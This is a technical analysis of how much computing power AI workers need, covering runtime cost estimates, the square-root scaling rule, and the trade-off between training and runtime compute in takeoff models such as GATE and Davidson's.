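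When tasks are at the edge of what a model can do, most of the cost comes from failed attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models attempted each of 68 mathematical conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and reached the spending limit on the other 66. At the nominal limit, those failures cost $19,800, or $9,900 per success. The other four models resolved none, so their R on these problems is effectively infinite. A headcount based only on successful attempts would leave out nearly all the computation.

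### When the hourly cost is not constant

Both GATE's formula and the token method treat R as fixed for a given task and model, so twice the compute does twice the work. Evidence on longer tasks suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates agents' hourly costs from a METR chart of how their time horizons grow as they spend more on each task. Ord divided each agent's cost per task by its time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on 90-minute tasks.

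These figures probably overstate the cost. METR estimated prices for some of OpenAI's models from the prices of an older, expensive model, and Ord warns that the true costs could be several times lower. The method also divides the spending an agent needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. Some of that money pays for successes on much longer tasks, which raise the measured horizon, so the result can be far higher than what an agent spends on a typical task near the horizon length. Epoch AI's token counts for GPT-5 imply $1 to $10 for an hour-long software task. The two results are compatible if most hour-long tasks are cheap and the last gains in ability are expensive.

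Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses other METR results to estimate that, on tasks models already solve, about half an hour of H100 time replaces an hour of expert labor. This is 5e14 FLOP/s of rated capacity per worker, half the brain anchor, and would give the example about 6.3 million workers running continuously. The estimate is rough and informal, and it starts from prices, so it includes any profit the seller makes.

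The clearest evidence that R can rise with the amount of work comes from METR (2026), which had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then started agents from an existing record and measured their "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as people would for the same money.

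The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then slowed down, while human contributors have kept finding new ones at a fairly steady cost. These agents were cheaper than people on a small budget but more expensive on a large one, so no single R describes them. A takeoff model that divides runtime compute by an R measured on the first $1,000 of work would greatly overestimate the number of AI workers for the next $100,000.

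In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was chip time for the agents' experiments rather than for running the language model. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less, but any research task that requires experiments will have some of this cost. If the modeller includes experiments in R, R is higher. If the modeller treats them as a separate input, as the AI Futures Model does, R is lower but fewer chips are left to run workers. Counting experiments in both places, or in neither, would be a mistake.

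All these measurements also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If hardware performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, that still leaves a nearly ninefold annual fall to explain. Unless sellers' profit margins shrank, most of that must come from models that need less computation for the same result.

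Training efficiency has improved much more slowly, by 1.7 to 2.5 times a year according to *GATE*. A takeoff model that also applies this rate to running AI would underestimate how fast the AI workforce grows on tasks AI can already do. The difference may be smaller than the benchmarks suggest, since developers focus especially on abilities that are easy to test.

### Choosing an estimate

The table applies the main estimates to the example. It counts copies that run all year, so each figure would be up to 4.4 times higher if measured in human working years.

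| Estimate | R, in FLOP/year | Workers at rated speed | Workers at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token method, 1e11 active parameters, 100 tokens a second | 6.3e20 | 160 million | 32 million |
| Brain anchor | 3.2e22 | 3.2 million | 630,000 |
| GATE, every task staffed equally | 4.8e22 | 2.1 million | 410,000 |
| GATE, hardest task | 1e24 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Davidson's value, with a tenfold adjustment for software progress since 2020, would share the brain anchor's row.

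The estimates differ mostly because they are for different kinds of worker. The token method applies to a present-day model doing work it can already do. The brain anchor applies to a machine that could do anything a person can, including work for which no current model is good enough at any price. GATE's highest value adds a margin in case engineers do worse than evolution. It is therefore consistent to think that an AI programmer needs 1e14 FLOP/s today and that the first AI able to run a company will need 1e16 FLOP/s.

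The brain anchor and GATE's upper values are therefore best for questions about full automation, where there is nothing yet to measure. They can show, to within a few orders of magnitude, whether a scenario has enough chips, but they can't be used to forecast the workforce in a particular year. The token method suits near-term questions about a known model, such as how many customer enquiries a data centre could handle, provided the tokens per enquiry come from real use. Its result shouldn't be extended to the whole economy, because the tasks AI can't yet do are likely to need more computation.

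For a simulation that goes from partial to full automation, a task-by-task schedule like GATE's is the natural choice, and measurements can improve its lower and middle parts. These measurements should include failed attempts, use mean rather than median costs, and come from jobs about as long as those in the model. The modeller should also let R fall over time for the easier tasks. For tasks at the top of the schedule, the modeller still has to rely on the brain anchor or guess how large the models that do them will be.

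## How the cost of running a model grows with the compute used to train it

Takeoff models forecast how much compute developers will use to train future AI models, whose parameter counts aren't yet known. Training compute roughly predicts a model's size, and size determines how much compute each token takes. If developers get the best performance they can from their training compute, the compute per token grows with the square root of the training compute. A model trained with a hundred times more compute then needs ten times as much compute to generate each token.

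### Deriving the square-root rule

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because the system also works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs twice as much as the forward calculation. The training compute is therefore

C = 6ND

where N is now the number of parameters (not workers) and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed C, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, and fitted the formula

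L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error from having too few parameters and the error from seeing too little text. The N that minimises L for a given C is proportional to C raised to the power β/(α+β). The fitted values of α and β are similar (0.34 and 0.28), so this power is a little under a half. Two other methods, which estimate the best model size for each value of C without using the formula, give powers of 0.50 and 0.49.

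Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so

N = √(C/120)

and each generated token costs 2N. The compute that trained the model could instead have generated C/2N = 3D tokens. Since D also grows as √C, so does the number of workers that this amount of compute could run. The table assumes that a worker needs 100 tokens a second all year and that chips run at their rated speed.

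| Training compute, in FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per generated token | Workers the training compute could run for a year | Workers on the example's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8e11 | 1,700 | 170 million |
| 1e26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.8e12 | 17,000 | 17 million |
| 1e28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 1.8e13 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |

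The last two columns move in opposite directions. A fixed set of chips, such as the $100 billion purchase, runs fewer workers when the model was trained with more compute. But a company that can afford the largest of these training runs has far more chips than one that can afford only the smallest, and it can run a hundred times as many workers as the smaller company if each uses the compute it trained with.

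The best direct test of the rule is Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task and used a quarter of the compute per token.

The exact power matters over long extrapolations. An earlier study by OpenAI researchers put it at 0.73, which would make tokens 29 times as costly after a hundredfold increase in training compute, instead of ten times. At 0.46, the lowest of the three estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues, they would be about eight times as costly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, questions the narrow confidence interval around that lowest estimate, 0.454 to 0.455.

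The training compute in the 1e28 row is also more than 17,000 times that of Chinchilla or Gopher, the only two large models in the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, in which case the rule overstates the runtime compute per token. But a developer who couldn't find 183 trillion useful tokens might spend the extra compute on training a larger model, which would need more runtime compute per token than the table shows.

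### Many copies before very capable ones

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden uses the 3D result to argue that AI will be plentiful before it is better than human experts. If training takes a year, the same chips can then generate three times as many tokens per year as the model was trained on. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, that is about 200 million tokens a second. A model ten times larger would need a hundred times the compute to train, and its training chips could generate ten times as many tokens.

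Finnveden uses this to set a lower limit on how many tokens the world could generate with any model it has enough compute to train. He starts from an estimate that the world's AI chips supplied 4e21 FLOP/s and assumes that people would use a quarter of them to run AI of about human level. At 50% utilisation, a year of training on that quarter produces a model with about 11 trillion parameters, which the same chips can run at about 23 million tokens a second. This rate is the minimum whatever the size of the first human-level AI. If the model is smaller, each token takes less compute, so the same chips generate more of them. If it is larger, its developers must have had more chips to train it, and running it on those chips also generates more tokens in total.

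At 50 tokens a second per copy, 23 million tokens a second is roughly 500,000 copies. Finnveden points out that this is far more tokens each second than there are people doing AI research at any moment. If one token of AI output were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would already be doing nearly all the research. The first AI systems to contribute more than people do should therefore be worse per token than a human researcher is per second. They would make up for it by thinking for longer, dividing work into small pieces, or producing many solutions and choosing the best.

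This conclusion depends on a large number of copies making up for the lower quality of each one. Finnveden acknowledges that if they can't, people might keep doing most AI research until AI suddenly becomes good enough to take over that work. The argument also assumes that models will keep needing about as much training data for their size as they do now. If developers learned to train equally good models on a tenth of the text, the training chips could run only a tenth as many copies for each year of training.

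Longer training tasks would increase the number of tokens per second that the training chips could process. If each example a model learns from is an hour-long task instead of a single token, training takes far more compute for the same model size. Finnveden calculates that the chips used for a three-month training run of this sort, for a model with 100 trillion parameters, could process the equivalent of about a trillion tokens a second.

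The minimum grows with the square root of the world's compute. With the 15 million H100 equivalents reported in January 2026, it is about 43 million tokens a second, or 430,000 workers at 100 tokens a second each. That would expand AI research enormously but add very little to a world labor force of 3.6 billion. The argument therefore supports a rapid increase in research labor much better than rapid automation of the whole economy.

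### Why models can be smaller than the rule predicts

The 20-token rule minimises the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but a company that expects many customers also needs compute to run it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) therefore minimise the total, which is 6ND for training plus 2N for every token the model will process over its lifetime. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the 20-token rule, when the model is expected to process 10 trillion tokens, they recommend using 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training data. Training then takes about 29% more compute, but running the model takes 55% less per token, and the total falls by 28%.

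This is overtraining, and developers do a lot of it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. The square-root rule would predict 77 billion parameters from the compute used, nearly ten times the actual number. The 8-billion-parameter version took more than twice as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but it takes about 1/22 as much compute per token to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

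Overtraining lowers the compute per token for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't necessarily change how fast the compute per token grows. If developers always use *r* tokens per parameter, then N = √(C/(6*r*)), and the compute per token still grows with the square root of C. Growth is slower only while the ratio keeps rising, as it did between GPT-3 (fewer than 2 tokens per parameter) and Llama 3.

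It is unclear how far the ratio of training tokens to parameters can rise. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for their smallest model, and up to 1,000 for the larger models they trained that far. But each improvement took exponentially more text, and formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the practical limit at about 16 times as much training compute, in exchange for a fivefold reduction in the compute needed to generate each token.

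Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the compute needed per token, by dividing much of the network into parts called experts and using only a few for each token. Suppose 90% of a model's parameters are in experts, and one expert in sixteen is active at a time. Each token then uses only about 16% of the parameters, and so takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as in a "dense" model, which uses every parameter. Training takes less compute too, so a modeller has to count active parameters in both formulas. However, the chips still have to store all the parameters, and when many users share a model, the chips read nearly all of them.

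In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Running the small model takes only as much compute as its size requires, but part of its ability comes from the compute used to train the larger model. If the imitation works only for certain tasks, the saving in runtime compute applies only to those tasks. For example, a company might use a distilled model for customer service and still need the larger model for research.

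Developers mostly keep the sizes of recent leading models secret, but Epoch AI's guess that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters gives a rough idea of how far the industry has moved from the rule. Under the rule, models of that size would be trained with 3e23 to 1.1e25 FLOP. *GATE* puts the largest training run before 2025 at 5e25 FLOP, for which the rule predicts about 650 billion parameters. The comparison is only suggestive because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute.

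### Memory, long documents and reasoning

The square-root rule counts only the arithmetic of passing a token through the network. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) also counts the time chips spend moving data. In the simplest case, the chip time per token is either the time to do the arithmetic or the time to read the parameters from memory divided by the number of text streams that share the reading, whichever is larger. On an H100 storing each parameter in 16 bits, the two are equal at about 300 streams. With only 30 streams, each token takes ten times as much chip time as with 300.

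Both quantities are proportional to the number of parameters, so in this simple case a memory limit raises the cost of a token without changing how it grows with training. In larger installations, chips have to exchange results many times for every token, which limits speed. Erdil shows that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's size. This agrees well with measurements of Google's PaLM models, whose best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

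Combined with the square-root rule, this means that a hundred times more training compute makes each copy about three times slower. Erdil takes 400 tokens a second as the speed of the smallest Llama 3. From there, the three models in the table would generate about 120, 37 and 12 tokens a second. The table assumes 100, well above the largest model's speed. The chips could still produce the same total, but it would take about eight copies of the largest model to replace each of its workers in the table.

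Long documents also increase the arithmetic needed per token, because the model compares each new token with the text before it. The extra arithmetic grows with the length of that text. By Erdil's formula, for a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, it doubles the total per token at about 53,000 tokens of context and nearly triples it at 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, the stored record of the earlier text would take up about 260 gigabytes per stream, more than three H100s can hold. Newer designs compress this record, some by doing more arithmetic, but a modeller who uses 2N for an agent that works through a large archive will still underestimate R.

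For reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, R depends less on model size and more on the number of tokens per task. Developers can substitute this extra reasoning for some training, so two models with the same training compute can need very different amounts of runtime compute. Even if the rule correctly predicts the compute needed per token, it can't predict how many tokens a task will take.

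### Falling prices and more expensive models

Market prices reflect all these effects combined, along with changes in hardware and profit margins. Epoch AI compared the token prices of models that reached the same benchmark scores and found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became about 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest falls were recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will last.

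These figures make progress look too fast when newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

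This is much smaller than the ninefold annual fall that remained after adjusting Epoch AI's average for hardware. Threefold is probably the better starting value for how fast R falls on a task AI can already do, since it counts every token and removes much of the effect of competition. It is still uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The estimate also applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same method shows no clear improvement on those questions after adjusting for hardware.

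In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a similar split between cheap models and leading ones. Token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, and prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years. Flagship prices show almost no steady trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

The cost of getting the best available performance has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, from only a handful of record-setting models, that running the top model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The square-root rule explains little of this increase. *GATE* cites a trend in which training compute grows by five orders of magnitude a decade, or 3.2-fold a year, so the rule predicts that compute per token will grow 1.8-fold a year. If hardware costs fall by 30% a year, the cost per token rises by only about 25% a year.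 Most of the increase must come from something else, such as longer reasoning or higher profit margins.

A takeoff model therefore needs R to change in two ways. As developers train larger models, the newest tasks that AI can do may need more compute per worker. Once AI can do a task, the compute needed for it falls each year, so Epoch AI argues that the burden of heavy runtime compute use may not last. A takeoff model that includes only the increase will underestimate the supply of AI labor for older tasks, and one that applies the decrease to every task will underestimate the compute needed for the first AI workers on a new task.

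### Comparing the rule with GATE

GATE sets training and runtime requirements separately, so the square-root rule provides a check on whether they fit together. By default, automating every task takes a training run of 10^36.5 FLOP. That is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the 5e25 FLOP of the largest run at the start of the simulation. GATE assumes that automation of new tasks begins when 55% of this distance remains, so the gap between the easiest new task and the hardest is about 5.9 orders of magnitude. (One heading in the paper gives 52%, which would make it 5.6.)

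Under the square-root rule, compute per token should rise by about 3 orders of magnitude when training requirements span 5.9. GATE's runtime requirement instead rises by 9 orders of magnitude across all tasks, or by 8.1 if we leave out the tenth of tasks that AI can already do at the start. For the rule to produce an increase of 9, training requirements would have to span 18 orders of magnitude.

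The disagreement is largest for the easier tasks. The next table applies the rule to GATE's training requirements, with software fixed at its early 2025 level.

| | Easiest new task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in FLOP | 3.6e30 | 3.2e36 |
| GATE's minimum R, in FLOP/year | 8e15 | 1e24 |
| FLOP per token under the square-root rule | 3.5e14 | 3.2e17 |
| Time to generate one token with GATE's R | 16 days | 10 seconds |

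For its minimum R, GATE assumes that developers have overtrained the model as far as they can, which according to the paper could reduce the compute needed to run it by a factor of about ten. That would reduce the time per token to 1.6 days for the easiest new task and one second for the hardest. Human thought runs at about eight tokens a second, so GATE's value for the hardest task is too low by a factor of about eight, which is small given the uncertainty. Its value for the easiest new task is too low by a factor of about a million.

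This mismatch comes from combining two unrelated sources. GATE bases its lowest R on an early character-recognition network, but assumes that the next tasks to be automated need a training run about 70,000 times larger than any before 2025. Some of those tasks might suit tiny distilled models, but most seem very unlikely to.

A modeller who trusts the rule could keep GATE's value of R for the hardest task and set R only 3 orders of magnitude lower for the easiest new one. The chips in the example would then support about 90 million workers on the easiest new task instead of 13 trillion. With every task automated and equally staffed, they would support about 760,000 workers instead of 2.1 million. The choice therefore matters most early in a takeoff, when GATE's defaults let AI workers do newly automated tasks with almost no compute. The true slope is probably steeper than the rule's, since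 harder tasks tend to need more tokens as well as larger models. But to match GATE's slope, the hardest task would have to take more than 100,000 times as many tokens per hour of human work as the easiest new one.

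## Reaching the same capability with less training and more runtime compute

The square-root rule does not specify how many tokens a model uses on a task. An undertrained model can sometimes still do a task by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Takeoff models that include this possibility let AI start doing a task before any training run is large enough for AI to do it with little runtime compute, but each worker-equivalent then uses more chips. The effect on takeoff depends on how much runtime compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute, and on how much training compute developers can replace this way before extra runtime compute stops helping.

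### How extra runtime compute improves answers

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so a model that answers immediately can do very little computation on a hard problem. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps first, which lets it do more computation, build on earlier steps, and sometimes correct its own mistakes.

Game programs use extra compute to search. A chess program can look several moves ahead before it chooses, and it tends to play better the more positions it examines. Searching works well because the program has the exact rules, so it can calculate the position each move leads to.

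A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing a correct answer in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300. But something has to pick out the correct answer. An automatic test can do this for a computer program, while a lawyer may have to read all 300 versions of a piece of legal advice.

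Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. The larger model would need about 30 times as much compute per token, so generating 100 solutions with the small model uses only about 3.3 times as much compute as generating one with the large model, plus the compute needed to choose between them. This is a very good trade if both models train on the same amount of text, because the small model then needs only one-thirtieth of the training compute.

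### Measurements from games and language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and runtime compute in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect two opposite sides of a board by placing tokens. Jones trained about 200 models of different sizes with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a search explores where they lead. The search covered 64 positions per move during training. Jones then tested models on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

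Using ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. In takeoff models, the tradeoff slope *m* is the number of orders of magnitude of runtime compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. A factor of 15 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so *m* was about 1.2. The tradeoff was limited because the search could not shrink below one position, however much training was used, and each model's strength levelled off as the search grew.

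Jones had not expected search to replace training so easily, since choosing one move takes far less compute than a training run. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far several techniques can trade training compute for runtime compute. The table gives their estimates in orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI reproduces them. The slope in the last column is the runtime figure divided by the training figure.

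| Technique | Training compute | Runtime compute | Implied slope *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning, which removes less useful parameters | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The table includes overtraining and pruning because a developer can also skip them, which saves training compute but increases the compute needed to run the model.

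As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to cut either training or runtime compute about tenfold in return for increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Repeated sampling is an exception when checking answers takes little compute, since a million times more runtime compute can then replace a thousand times more training compute. They expect the range of this tradeoff to grow as models get larger. In games, by contrast, the range for tree search suddenly shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect play. They gave no estimate for written-out reasoning, which has since become one of the main ways of using extra runtime compute.

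### The multiplier and the penalty in GATE

*GATE* represents the exchange with the formula

C_total = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the compute in the largest training run and ι (the Greek letter iota) is the runtime multiplier, the factor by which runtime compute exceeds its minimum. Suppose the largest training run used 1e30 FLOP, the multiplier is 100 and *m* is 2. Then C_total is 1e30 × 100^(1/2), or 1e31 FLOP. The AI can do tasks that would otherwise take a training run ten times larger.

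This formula determines which tasks AI can do at all. The extra cost appears in R, the runtime requirement, which for each task is the minimum R multiplied by

max(1, required training / actual training)^m

When the largest training run is big enough for the task, the ratio is 1 or less and the task needs only its minimum R. If the task needs ten times as much training as the model has had, R rises by a factor of 10², or 100. Each task has its own ratio, so simple tasks still need little runtime compute.

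The next table shows the effect on the example's $100 billion of chips, assuming a largest training run of 1e30 FLOP, a minimum R of 1e22 FLOP/year for every task, and GATE's default limit of 100,000 on the multiplier.

| Training the task calls for, in FLOP | Runtime multiplier | Workers the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 1e30 or less | 1 | 10 million |
| 1e31 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1e32 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
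| 3.2e32 | 100,000 | 100 |
| More than 3.2e32 | Not possible | 0 |

These counts depend heavily on the slope, *m*, which GATE lets users set from 1 to 4. For a task that needs ten times more training than the model has had, the chips could run 1 million workers at *m* = 1, but only 1,000 at *m* = 4.

With the default values, runtime compute can make up for a training run about 316 times too small (the square root of 100,000). On GATE's schedule for automation, this raises the share of tasks that AI can do by as much as 38 percentage points. AI can start doing new tasks once the largest training run reaches about 1e28 FLOP, instead of 3.6e30.

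### Whether the limit of 100,000 is too high

Epoch AI sets the default limit at 5 orders of magnitude. Four is the midpoint of a range of 2 to 6 that it takes from Villalobos and Atkinson, and the remaining one comes from skipping the overtraining assumed in GATE's minimum R.

The midpoint fits few real tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson found a span of 6 orders of magnitude when a computer can easily check the work, and at most 1.6 with any other technique. A program that has to pass a set of tests might justify a multiplier of a million, while a management decision might justify less than a hundred. GATE applies the same limit to both. Its lowest setting, 1,000, is closer to the evidence for most work.

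However, the default slope of 2 is also higher than the slopes of most techniques, which partly offsets the high limit. If a developer skips overtraining and uses repeated sampling with expensive checking, and the two effects add up fully, about 2.15 orders of magnitude of runtime compute replace 2.2 orders of magnitude of training. GATE allows slightly more replacement, up to 2.5 orders of magnitude, but this requires 5 orders of magnitude of runtime compute. For a shortfall of 2.2 orders of magnitude, R rises about 25,000-fold in GATE, compared with about 140-fold for the combined techniques.

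Techniques that work in similar ways will overlap, so 2.2 is optimistic for most tasks. Even so, GATE's defaults may be roughly right about which tasks AI can reach but greatly underestimate how many workers the chips could then run. If a modeller corrects only the slope, setting *m* to 1.2 and leaving the limit at 100,000, runtime compute could make up for a training run more than 10,000 times too small, which goes beyond any of these measurements.

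### How the exchange shortens Davidson's timelines

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the world could run 10 trillion copies, far more than it would need. Davidson therefore considers what would happen if people used some of this capacity earlier to make up for a smaller training run.

Davidson gives an example in which full training requires 1e36 FLOP, but the largest run so far used 1e34. If the world had enough runtime compute for 100 billion copies of the fully trained AI, it might use that compute to get the output of 1 billion copies from the less trained one. In this example, a hundred times more runtime compute makes up for a hundredfold shortfall in training, so *m* is 1. Elsewhere Davidson suggests that a training run ten times too small might need 100 times as much thinking time, which makes *m* equal to 2. With that value, the same chips would do the work of only 10 million copies.

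The argument holds for AI research with either slope. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for leading AI systems, so even 10 million extra researchers would transform the field. The slope matters much more for the whole economy, since 10 million workers are less than 0.3% of the world's labor force.

Davidson thinks using more runtime compute could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including this effect in the Full Takeoff Model brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario. This is plausible given the model's other assumptions. Davidson expects the effective compute in the largest training run to grow in the long run by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year without help from AI. At that rate, saving two orders of magnitude saves five years.

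Reaching full automation earlier doesn't necessarily make takeoff shorter. If runtime compute replaces the same amount of training for every task, AI will also be able to do 20% of tasks sooner. In Davidson's analysis, the limit on how much training runtime compute can replace is the last of the seven parameters that matter most for the speed of takeoff. Replacing training this way also requires spare chips, and there would be fewer of them if full automation took much less training than Davidson expects.

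### Whether anyone would pay for it

Employers may not buy an AI that uses 10,000 times the usual runtime compute to do a job, because they already have people who can do the work and would also have to pay to fit the AI into it. Substituting runtime compute for training could therefore be technically possible but have little effect on the economy.

The size of the problem depends on how cheap a fully trained AI would be. If the AI costs *a* a year and the person it replaces costs *w*, an employer can afford a runtime multiplier of at most *w*/*a*. The largest affordable shortfall in training is therefore

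(w/a)^(1/m)

Suppose the fully trained AI would cost $500 a year to run and the employee costs $50,000. The employer can afford to multiply runtime compute by 100, which makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training at *m* = 2. GATE's full multiplier of 100,000 would be affordable only if the fully trained AI cost no more than 50 cents a year.

At the top of GATE's schedule, the compute needed per worker becomes absurdly large. The hardest task's minimum R is 1e24 FLOP/year, and multiplying it by 100,000 gives 1e29 FLOP/year, so the whole $100 billion purchase would run a single worker.

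*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, cost about $3,000 per visual puzzle in the ARC-AGI test at its most expensive setting. It solved 88% of the puzzles, while the average worker on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, solved 75%. Nobody would hire o3 for such puzzles at that price, but the post also estimates that runtime costs fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same work would cost about $30 after two years, so a high price may only delay the use of AI.

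The objection is also weaker for work whose results many people can use. A firm might pay thousands of dollars for a better chip design, but never to answer one customer's email. Exchanging training for runtime compute is therefore more relevant to research than to most other jobs, and AI research is where extra workers would speed up a takeoff most. Buyers also seem to want more runtime compute than they can get. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. However, a shortage could keep prices high, and some of the demand may come from cheap, routine uses.

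GATE already accounts for part of this objection, because its planner pays for extra runtime compute only when the added output justifies the cost. The objection applies more strongly to Davidson's milestones. They describe what AI could profitably automate, so a simulation that checks only whether there are enough chips may date them too early.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes runtime compute that improves a model's performance for outside users from runtime compute that a company uses internally as part of training. AlphaZero is a simple example of the second use. Its search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns from games played with the search. A developer who does this with a language model uses a lot of runtime compute to produce the training data, but the improved model may later give similar answers with much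 less. The penalty on R would then be temporary, but the compute used to produce the data would count as training compute.

### Evidence from reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. According to *Scaling inference*, o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose by the same amount each time its runtime compute was multiplied by a given factor. For example, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds ten percentage points, adding another ten requires going from 10,000 to 100,000.

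*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a finding that, on three tests, reasoning models outperform similar non-reasoning models by about as much as if they had been trained with ten times more compute. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the study during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 1e24 FLOP. The ban would achieve less if developers could easily use runtime compute instead.

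To estimate the exchange rate, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best results at each level of token use. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300. The study gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected slope is about the same as the one Jones found for Hex.

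The match is partly luck, because the data are rough. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the difference in training compute between the models could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 30-fold. That would put the slope between 0.8 and 2.3. Ruiloba Portilla also relied on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models.

Counting tokens rather than FLOP understates how effective runtime compute is. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold difference in training compute means a 3.2-fold difference in compute per token, so the models with less training would need only about 4.5 times as much runtime compute, and the slope would be about 0.7. The difference in compute per token can be smaller for mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.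 With that ratio, the slope would be about 1. In either case, GATE's default of 2 overstates the runtime compute needed to make up for the first tenfold shortfall in training compute on questions of this kind.

The exchange rate also varies by task for the same two models. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's, widening the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, though the comparison covers only two models at two levels of effort.

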